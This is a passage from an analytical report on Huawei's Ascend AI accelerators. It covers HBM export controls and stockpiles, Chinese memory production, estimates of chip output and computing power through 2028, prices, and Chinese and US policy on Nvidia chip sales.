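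The rule measures memory by its "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Published accounts disagree about the threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes the rule as covering HBM above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, while CSIS says the country-wide ban begins at 3.3. The difference probably comes from a licence exception for HBM that the same rule created, which the department announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Anything above 2 is controlled, but a seller can use the exception for stacks below 3.3 if it meets certain conditions. The conditions CSIS mentions are that the seller must deal directly with the final user and that the memory can't go into AI chips.

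The 910C's HBM2E memory exceeds both limits. Each stack covers about 110 square millimetres and delivers 400 gigabytes per second, so its bandwidth density is about 3.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. In practice, the rule allows some sales of HBM2, which dates from 2016, and blocks everything newer.

### Thirteen million stacks

Chinese companies had plenty of warning, because officials and the press had discussed the restrictions for months and the rule took effect four weeks after it was announced. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. They estimate a total of 13 million when other suppliers and routes are included. Samsung had a good reason to sell, because it had won little business from Western accelerator makers.

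A 910C needs eight 16 GB memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages work after assembly, which would reduce the total to about 1 million.

Epoch AI also estimates how much of the stock was left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei's share was 80% of 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks.
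2. In late 2024 and 2025, it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These contain 6.1 million stacks, and failed packages raise the number used to 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks could go into 350,000 packages, of which about 280,000 would work.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed percentages and on a stockpile figure from a single research firm. If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had almost 50% more stacks left over.

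Patel and colleagues expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stock to last into 2026. Both consider memory a tighter limit on Ascend production than logic dies. The Chinese government seems to agree. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

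Huawei can't use leftover HBM2E stacks in its newest chip, the 950DT. That chip has room for four stacks and needs 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so each stack has to deliver 1 terabyte per second, 2.5 times as much as each stack in the 910C. Any remaining HBM2E is useful only for making more of the older chips.

### Is the 950PR's memory HBM?

Huawei calls the memory in the 950PR HiBL 1.0 and that in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0. It describes both as its own HBM technologies but has not detailed where or how they are made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei may call them its own only because it designed them. It also designed the Ascend logic dies, many of which TSMC manufactured.

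Sources disagree about whether HiBL is HBM at all:

| Evidence that HiBL is HBM | Evidence that it isn't |
|---|---|
| Huawei says it is | A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies |
| The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, which uses HBM | The 950PR has only half of the 910C's bandwidth |
| | CXMT made too little HBM in early 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, but plenty of LPDDR |

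The 950PR's capacity and bandwidth don't require HBM. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 also reaches 1.6 terabytes per second, using GDDR7, a type of memory made for graphics cards. The production schedule is better evidence that the 950PR doesn't use HBM. Huawei was already mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, when its stock of Korean HBM was too slow for the 950DT but still useful for 910Cs. Using a common type of memory in the 950PR would have let Huawei make both 950PRs and 910Cs.

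Huawei may have some basis for calling HiBL HBM, though. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT could have built Huawei a custom memory somewhere between LPDDR and HBM. Huawei might call that memory HBM if it has stacked dies and a wide connection, even if it doesn't meet the industry standard. HiBL probably isn't HBM in the usual sense, but settling the question would take a teardown showing how the memory dies connect to each other and to the logic.

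### CXMT and XMC

Huawei needs real HBM for the 950DT. The main Chinese candidate to supply it is CXMT, which makes DRAM, the memory used in computers, phones and HBM stacks.

Huawei's accelerators have a home-grown architecture, but the Chinese memory it hopes to use with them, made by CXMT, derives from a foreign design. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's memory cell to Qimonda, a German manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents and, by its leaders' account, obtained 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents. It also hired a senior Qimonda engineer who could explain which parts of the design to keep, and recruited heavily in South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

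CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but HBM is a tiny part of its business. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, when CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity.

Many of those wafers will be wasted. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's DRAM dies for HBM3 are usable and that 70% of finished eight-die stacks work, so only about 25% of its output is usable in the end. If every die added to a stack carries the same risk, each addition succeeds about 95.6% of the time (0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70). Only 58% of twelve-die stacks would then work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The real figure would probably be lower, because taller stacks are harder to bond and cool.

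This may affect which version of the 950DT customers receive. Huawei lists a 144 GB version and a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that those shipping in 2026 have 96 GB. With four stacks, the 96 GB version needs 24 GB per stack, which can be built from eight 3 GB dies, while the 144 GB version needs 36 GB per stack, or twelve such dies.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. An ordinary DRAM wafer yields more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer and earns a higher margin during the current worldwide shortage. CXMT's listing prospectus outlines 29.5 billion yuan of investment but doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push the company towards HBM, because state funds own much of CXMT and China needs the memory for AI.

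Epoch AI assumes in its model that a second manufacturer, XMC, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

### Does any Chinese company ship HBM in volume?

Accounts of Chinese HBM production still conflicted in late 2026. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Two months earlier, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed a report that CXMT was making HBM3E on a small scale.

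| Source | Date | Chinese HBM production |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | CXMT will make about 2 million stacks in 2026 |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | CXMT is struggling to supply HBM3 reliably |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | CXMT and XMC will supply Huawei with enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026 |
| TrendForce | September 2026 | CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E and plans a large expansion in 2027 |
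| Downing | November 2026 | No Chinese company makes HBM in volume |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as volume. At four stacks each, 240,000 950DTs would need 960,000 stacks, which is a lot for a new product but only about 7% of the stockpile that China built in 2024. Epoch AI's figure is also a projection from SemiAnalysis's estimates of wafer capacity, not a count of shipments, so it isn't independent of the other two forecasts.

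The timing also suggests a low figure for 2026. Epoch AI assumes a new HBM wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so wafers that CXMT starts after July mostly end up in chips completed the following year. According to TrendForce, Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, were still testing CXMT's HBM3E in September. Huawei may have an earlier or larger supply, but there is no public evidence of a Chinese source big enough to replace the Korean stockpile.

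Even a stack from CXMT is made partly with foreign technology. Making HBM requires machines that etch narrow vertical holes through each die and fill them with copper to connect the layers. The December 2024 rule restricted the most advanced of these machines, but Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers. CXMT had also stocked up on tools in 2024, when it expected the United States to blacklist it, though that didn't happen.

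### A wider connection

Huawei is also designing HBM and plans to present a design at ISSCC, a chip-design conference, in February 2027. The design's data pins are twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

More pins could compensate for slower memory. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins, so each has to carry about 7.8 gigabits per second for the stack to deliver 1 terabyte per second. With 2,048 pins, each has to carry only 3.9 gigabits per second, which is much easier for a manufacturer with an older process. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design of this general kind to catch up in bandwidth.

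But a better connection doesn't produce more DRAM dies or make them easier to stack. TechNode adds that it's unclear how close the design is to production. A custom interface also makes an uncertain memory supply harder to manage, because a chip designed for it can't use standard Korean stacks when Chinese ones run short.

### Prices in late 2026

Huawei raised the price of the 950DT before the chip went on sale. Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that the company was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract. AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer* summarises a Bloomberg story that put the increase for Huawei's best AI chip at 60% over the summer. The two reports may describe different contracts or starting dates.

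At its new price of $37,000, the 950DT offers only a little more than half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI had assumed that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300. Since it also has half the bandwidth, the two chips would have offered the same bandwidth per dollar. Few Chinese buyers can choose the B300, however, because the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell it to them.

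Reuters' sources blame the cost of HBM, while Bloomberg emphasises that demand is growing faster than supply. Prices for the older chips suggest that HBM isn't the whole explanation. Since the start of the year, the price of the 950PR has risen by about a third, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C by just over a fifth, from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. If HBM were the only cause, the 950PR's price should have risen less than the 910C's, since the 950PR probably doesn't contain any. But other kinds of DRAM have become more expensive too, and Huawei may have bought the 910C's memory in 2024, at much lower prices.

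The shortage of HBM is also worldwide. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory planned for its 2027 flagship. Export controls make China's position worse. Smuggled HBM still reaches Chinese chipmakers, but Reuters' sources say the chipmakers typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere do.

One large customer could use up most of what Huawei can make. TrendForce relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is two-thirds of the 240,000 that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support in 2026, although Huawei may deliver many of DeepSeek's chips after that year.

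Huawei doesn't seem to expect Chinese memory to be ready for its next flagship, the 960DT, either. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the chip's published specifications make it more plausible. If the 960DT's 288 GB and 9.6 terabytes per second are divided among eight stacks, each stack provides 36 GB and 1.2 terabytes per second, the same as a standard twelve-die stack of Korean HBM3E.

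## How many Ascend accelerators have been made?

Huawei doesn't publish production figures for Ascend. Outside estimates suggest it shipped about 1.9 million accelerators between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the total could reach 2.8 million by the end of the year. Each is rated slower than Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia makes far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

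### Estimates by year

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated the year's shipments at 805,000 and dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

That same month, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

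The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Its latest count is 572,000 for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives another research firm's forecast that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. Epoch AI made its own estimate for 2026 by calculating how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support.

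| Period | Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Packages shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Chips Huawei could make |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Up to 1 million | Dies, including existing stock |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Packages shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Packages produced |
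| 2025 | IDC, via The Decoder | 812,000 | Chips shipped in China |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, via TechNode | 572,000 | Chips shipped in China |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 600,000 | 910Cs planned |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Up to 1.6 million | Dies planned, including existing stock |
| 2026 | DIGITIMES | More than 1.06 million | High-end accelerators, forecast |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Packages, modelled |

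### Why the figures differ

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 is a count of dies, while Epoch AI's 1.5 million is a count of packages. Epoch AI's packages have two compute dies each, or 3 million in total. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each (1.2 million dies) and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies each (400,000 dies), for a total of 700,000 packages. Nearly all of the gap between 700,000 and 1.5 million packages comes from the 950PR, which isn't in Bloomberg's account of the plan.

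The sources still disagree about 2025 after this conversion. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, which would need about 1.46 million dies, while Bloomberg's sources gave a maximum of 1 million dies and only about 300,000 910Cs. IDC's count almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's total of 805,000 chips, and it's good evidence because IDC made it after the year had ended. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is weaker evidence because Epoch AI takes much of its data on Huawei's supplies from SemiAnalysis. These totals don't show how many of the chips were 910Cs, which have more than twice the rated speed of a 910B.

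Kessler's figure of 200,000 was too low for total supply. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2025 alone. Kessler may have meant something narrower, such as what SMIC could make without the die bank, Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies. His figure also matches what Huawei offered customers that year. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei said it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more set aside for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

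DIGITIMES seems to count fewer kinds of accelerators than IDC. Its forecast of 136% growth in 2026 implies that Chinese companies shipped about 900,000 high-end accelerators in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators of all kinds. The DIGITIMES forecast may therefore leave out some of Huawei's chips, and a total well above 1.06 million wouldn't contradict it.

### Will Huawei reach 1.5 million in 2026?

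Half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million comes from Huawei's shipping target. Insiders said in March that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs during the year, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Epoch AI adds its own estimates for the 910C and 950DT to that number. It notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the same total, but that figure was also what Huawei expected to ship.

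IDC counted 572,000 chips shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more, to reach 1.5 million. IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped roughly 500,000 in the second half of 2025, so its shipments grew much more slowly over the following six months. Growth could still speed up, because the 950PR was only due to ship in full volume from the second half of 2026.

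If Huawei misses the target, it will probably be because it can't make enough chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that production capacity was too tight to meet demand even from customers in China, 董 reports.

Revenue is another rough check. In April, Huawei expected its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). At the prices Huawei charged at the start of the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs (Epoch AI's estimates) would bring in about $12.5 billion. The forecast roughly matches that total without the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI also includes. Huawei based its forecast on orders it had already received, mostly for the 950PR, so it may have left out later sales of the 950DT. It may also have expected to deliver few 950DTs before 2027.

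### Converting chips to computing power

Adding up packages treats a 910B and a 950DT as equal. Epoch AI therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by that of an Nvidia H100:

1. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits. The result is 800 / 989, or about 0.8.
2. For the 950, it uses 8-bit speeds. The result is 1,000 / 1,979, or about 0.5.
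3. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s in 2026. Together they come to 430,000 × 0.8 + 1,070,000 × 0.5, or roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, each with about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's average chip, so its output, measured in computing power, would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%.

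With SemiAnalysis's mix of models, Huawei's 2025 output was worth about 580,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026, the number of chips made would rise by 86% but their combined computing power by only about half, because most of the new chips are 950s, which score lower than the 910C on this measure. If Bloomberg's sources were right and Huawei made far fewer 910Cs in 2025, that year's total was lower and computing power would grow faster.

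H100-equivalents don't account for memory or software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than the measure suggests, because Huawei's CANN software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's CUDA does. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters most in decode. The 1.5 million chips would have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s.

### Where the memory comes from

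Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 also shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory:

| Memory | Chips | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not HBM | 750,000 950PRs | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs | 34% | 44% | 44% |

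A third of the chips use foreign HBM, but they provide over 40% of the computing power because most of that HBM goes into 910Cs.

Between about a sixth and two-thirds of the 1.5 million chips could use Chinese memory, depending on who makes the 950PR's memory. The total is 990,000 chips if CXMT makes it, and 240,000, all of them 950DTs, if it comes from abroad.

Even the 240,000 may be too high, because Downing reports that China had no volume production of HBM. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would fall to 1.26 million, and foreign HBM would account for just over half of that output's computing power.

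The estimate of smuggled memory is the most speculative part. Epoch AI started with the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggling, converted it to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and attributed 80% of the result to Huawei. Patel and colleagues had earlier written that the two companies supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. In November 2026, Stan relayed a report by The Information that also described decoy processors and a route through Hong Kong.

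Revenue can rise for legitimate reasons, and smuggled HBM may well cost more than $15 a gigabyte, in which case the same revenue would represent less memory and fewer chips. Patel and colleagues also believed in September 2025 that this channel had closed, though others might remain.

Smuggling affects more than the 80,000 950DTs in the 2026 total. In Epoch AI's model, HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough stockpiled HBM for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Without smuggling, the 2026 total would be about 1.27 million.

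### The forecast that output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign HBM. They thought it would make fewer than 1 million. By their estimate, CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, some of them with foreign HBM. The forecast allowed for higher output if more foreign HBM was imported, but it did not include the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered accelerators with cheaper memory, such as LPDDR or GDDR, and rejected them as unsuitable for the leading language models or for serving models at scale. Later that month, Huawei announced the 950PR, which avoids much of this problem by specialising in prefill.

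The forecast was right about HBM. All 805,000 Ascends in SemiAnalysis's 2025 total used it. Epoch AI estimates that only 750,000 of the 2026 chips will use it, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory, so all the growth comes from the 950PR. Chinese HBM alone would support 240,000 chips, slightly below the range Patel and colleagues predicted. Those chips would use only about 1 million stacks, so CXMT may be producing less than the 2 million they expected.

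### Projections to 2028

Epoch AI also projected how much Huawei could produce if it had only Chinese HBM:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | About 120,000 | Just under 1 million |
| Nvidia's output, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | Nearly 100 million |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
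| Nvidia's overall lead in computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Nvidia's overall lead in memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The overall lead in computing power is the product of the two leads above it, or about 200 (73 × 2.7) in 2026 and about 100 (11 × 9) in 2028. Huawei's memory shortage would ease considerably, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much faster than Huawei's that the overall lead would only halve.

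The projection assumes that between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, CXMT more than triples its HBM production and Huawei's share of it falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The memory shortage is already affecting these designers. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices along with Huawei in 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years.

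The 2026 estimate depends most on timing. Epoch AI treats CXMT's capacity figures as year-end rates and allows for the five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The projection also assumes that HBM remains the bottleneck. If Huawei runs short of logic dies or packaging first, it will produce less than projected. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia leads Huawei by a factor of more than 20.

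Smuggling more HBM would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers could supply, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. This would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Accelerators without HBM could also make this projection too low. In 2026, the 950PR would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as Chinese HBM can support. Epoch AI saw no plans for more such chips in Huawei's roadmap through 2029, but its analysis predates the new roadmap of September 2026. The new roadmap includes the 960PR, another chip for prefill, due in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, total output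 could be well above the projection.

The earlier launch of the 960DT would probably make less difference, because that chip needs twice as much HBM as a 950DT and is about twice as fast. As long as HBM supply limits production, switching to the 960DT would give Huawei fewer, faster chips with about the same total computing power.

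## Do Chinese buyers and the Chinese state choose Ascend over Nvidia?

The Chinese state mostly chooses Ascend. It has kept most of Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland, even though the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell them and Huawei couldn't meet demand. China's big technology firms buy as many Ascends as they can get, but they still want Nvidia chips, which they import, rent abroad and buy on the grey market.

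### How the government turned against the H20

Chinese officials were steering firms away from Nvidia's chips before accusing the company of hiding anything in them. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's slowed-down H20. The guidance was informal, and Nvidia kept selling large numbers of H20s until April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for them.

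In July 2025, Washington told Nvidia that it would grant those licences. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to get into the chip or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It offered no technical evidence about the H20 itself. Members of Congress had proposed location tracking in the Chip Security Act that May, but the bill wasn't law and the H20 predated it.

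In August, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work. Sources told the Financial Times that this was because officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

The restrictions spread beyond the H20. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had first asked Huawei, Cambricon and others how their chips compared with Nvidia's China models, and concluded that the Chinese chips were at least as good. In November, according to Reuters, the government told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to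 remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The Financial Times also reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 15 January 2026. The department now reviews applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

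Under the rule's technical limits, a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth must be below 6.5 terabytes per second. TPP is the rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and with a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second it is within both limits. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of at least 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

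An exporter also has to show that American customers have enough chips, and can send China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States. The rule published in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and six other countries. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States.

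All these conditions apply to the people selling and using the chip. None requires the H200 to report its location or check for an operating licence, so it isn't a governed chip.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The United States permitted sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia hadn't shipped any there by spring 2026. In January, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip wasn't allowed in, according to Reuters, which reported later that month that China had approved a first batch. Tom's Hardware blamed contradictory instructions from the two governments. The United States insisted that Chinese customers use their H200s inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Chinese companies also can't avoid the US licence requirement by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department confirmed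 on 31 May that the requirement applies to their subsidiaries wherever they are, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

The Chinese government eased its limits on buying Nvidia chips slightly over the summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. That month, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department testified that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

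By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but China was issuing import licences case by case and made the companies keep most of their allowance off the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

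The US Commerce Department licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is over four times the number China was reportedly ready to let in.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

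Those sales seem too low to account for the stock in Hong Kong. A year earlier, an eight-card H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $37,000 per card. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 cards, and 600,000 cards would cost $22 billion. Nvidia's partners may be holding chips that Nvidia hasn't recorded as sales to China, or the sources' figure for the stock may be too high.

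### Nvidia's position on built-in controls

Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. On 5 August 2025, a few days after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber, published the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips have none of these and shouldn't have them. He argued that attackers could find and use any control that a government can use, and that a flaw in the hardware would be permanent. He accepted features such as remote wipe on a phone, because the owner decides whether to use them.

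In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install. The software stopped being optional for some foreign cloud companies in November 2026.

In private, Nvidia seems to have been less sceptical of the Chip Security Act than its industry association. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

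In early December 2026, the act had not yet been added to the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a version in March. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

Under the March text of the act, the Commerce Department could accept inspections, or even statements from the company, instead of pings from the chip. Rehman points out that the inspections needn't be a surprise, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. Inspections and statements would give the Chinese government little new reason to fear the hardware, but it would have more reason to fear pings, which would put a tracking function into every exported chip the act covers.

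### What the firms buy

Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, partly from orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are among its biggest customers. Tom's Hardware called the Ascend 950PR the main chip that China's largest technology companies were trying to buy, partly because DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Ascend.

Reuters reported in October that the same three companies had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to export legally. Their combined list price is over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chip customers in 2026. The companies may not receive all the cards, and deliveries could take years. They may have ordered them because they couldn't get enough Ascends. Several Chinese customers have ordered another Nvidia chip, tailored to China, which Nvidia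 planned to start shipping in small batches by the end of 2026, according to Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*.

Prices are better evidence of what buyers prefer, because Ascends and H200s are both scarce. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or 750,000 yuan per card. Huawei was quoting about 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT. The H200 has twice the 950DT's 8-bit arithmetic speed, 1.2 times its memory bandwidth and slightly less memory, yet it cost three times as much. The comparison is rough because it relies on one person's report of an asking price, the server includes other parts, and Huawei hadn't yet begun selling the 950DT when it quoted its price. Still, the premium suggests that some buyers would pay much more for an H200 than its rated speed alone justifies, because they value Nvidia's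 software and reliability.

Servers with banned Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

### What they rent and smuggle

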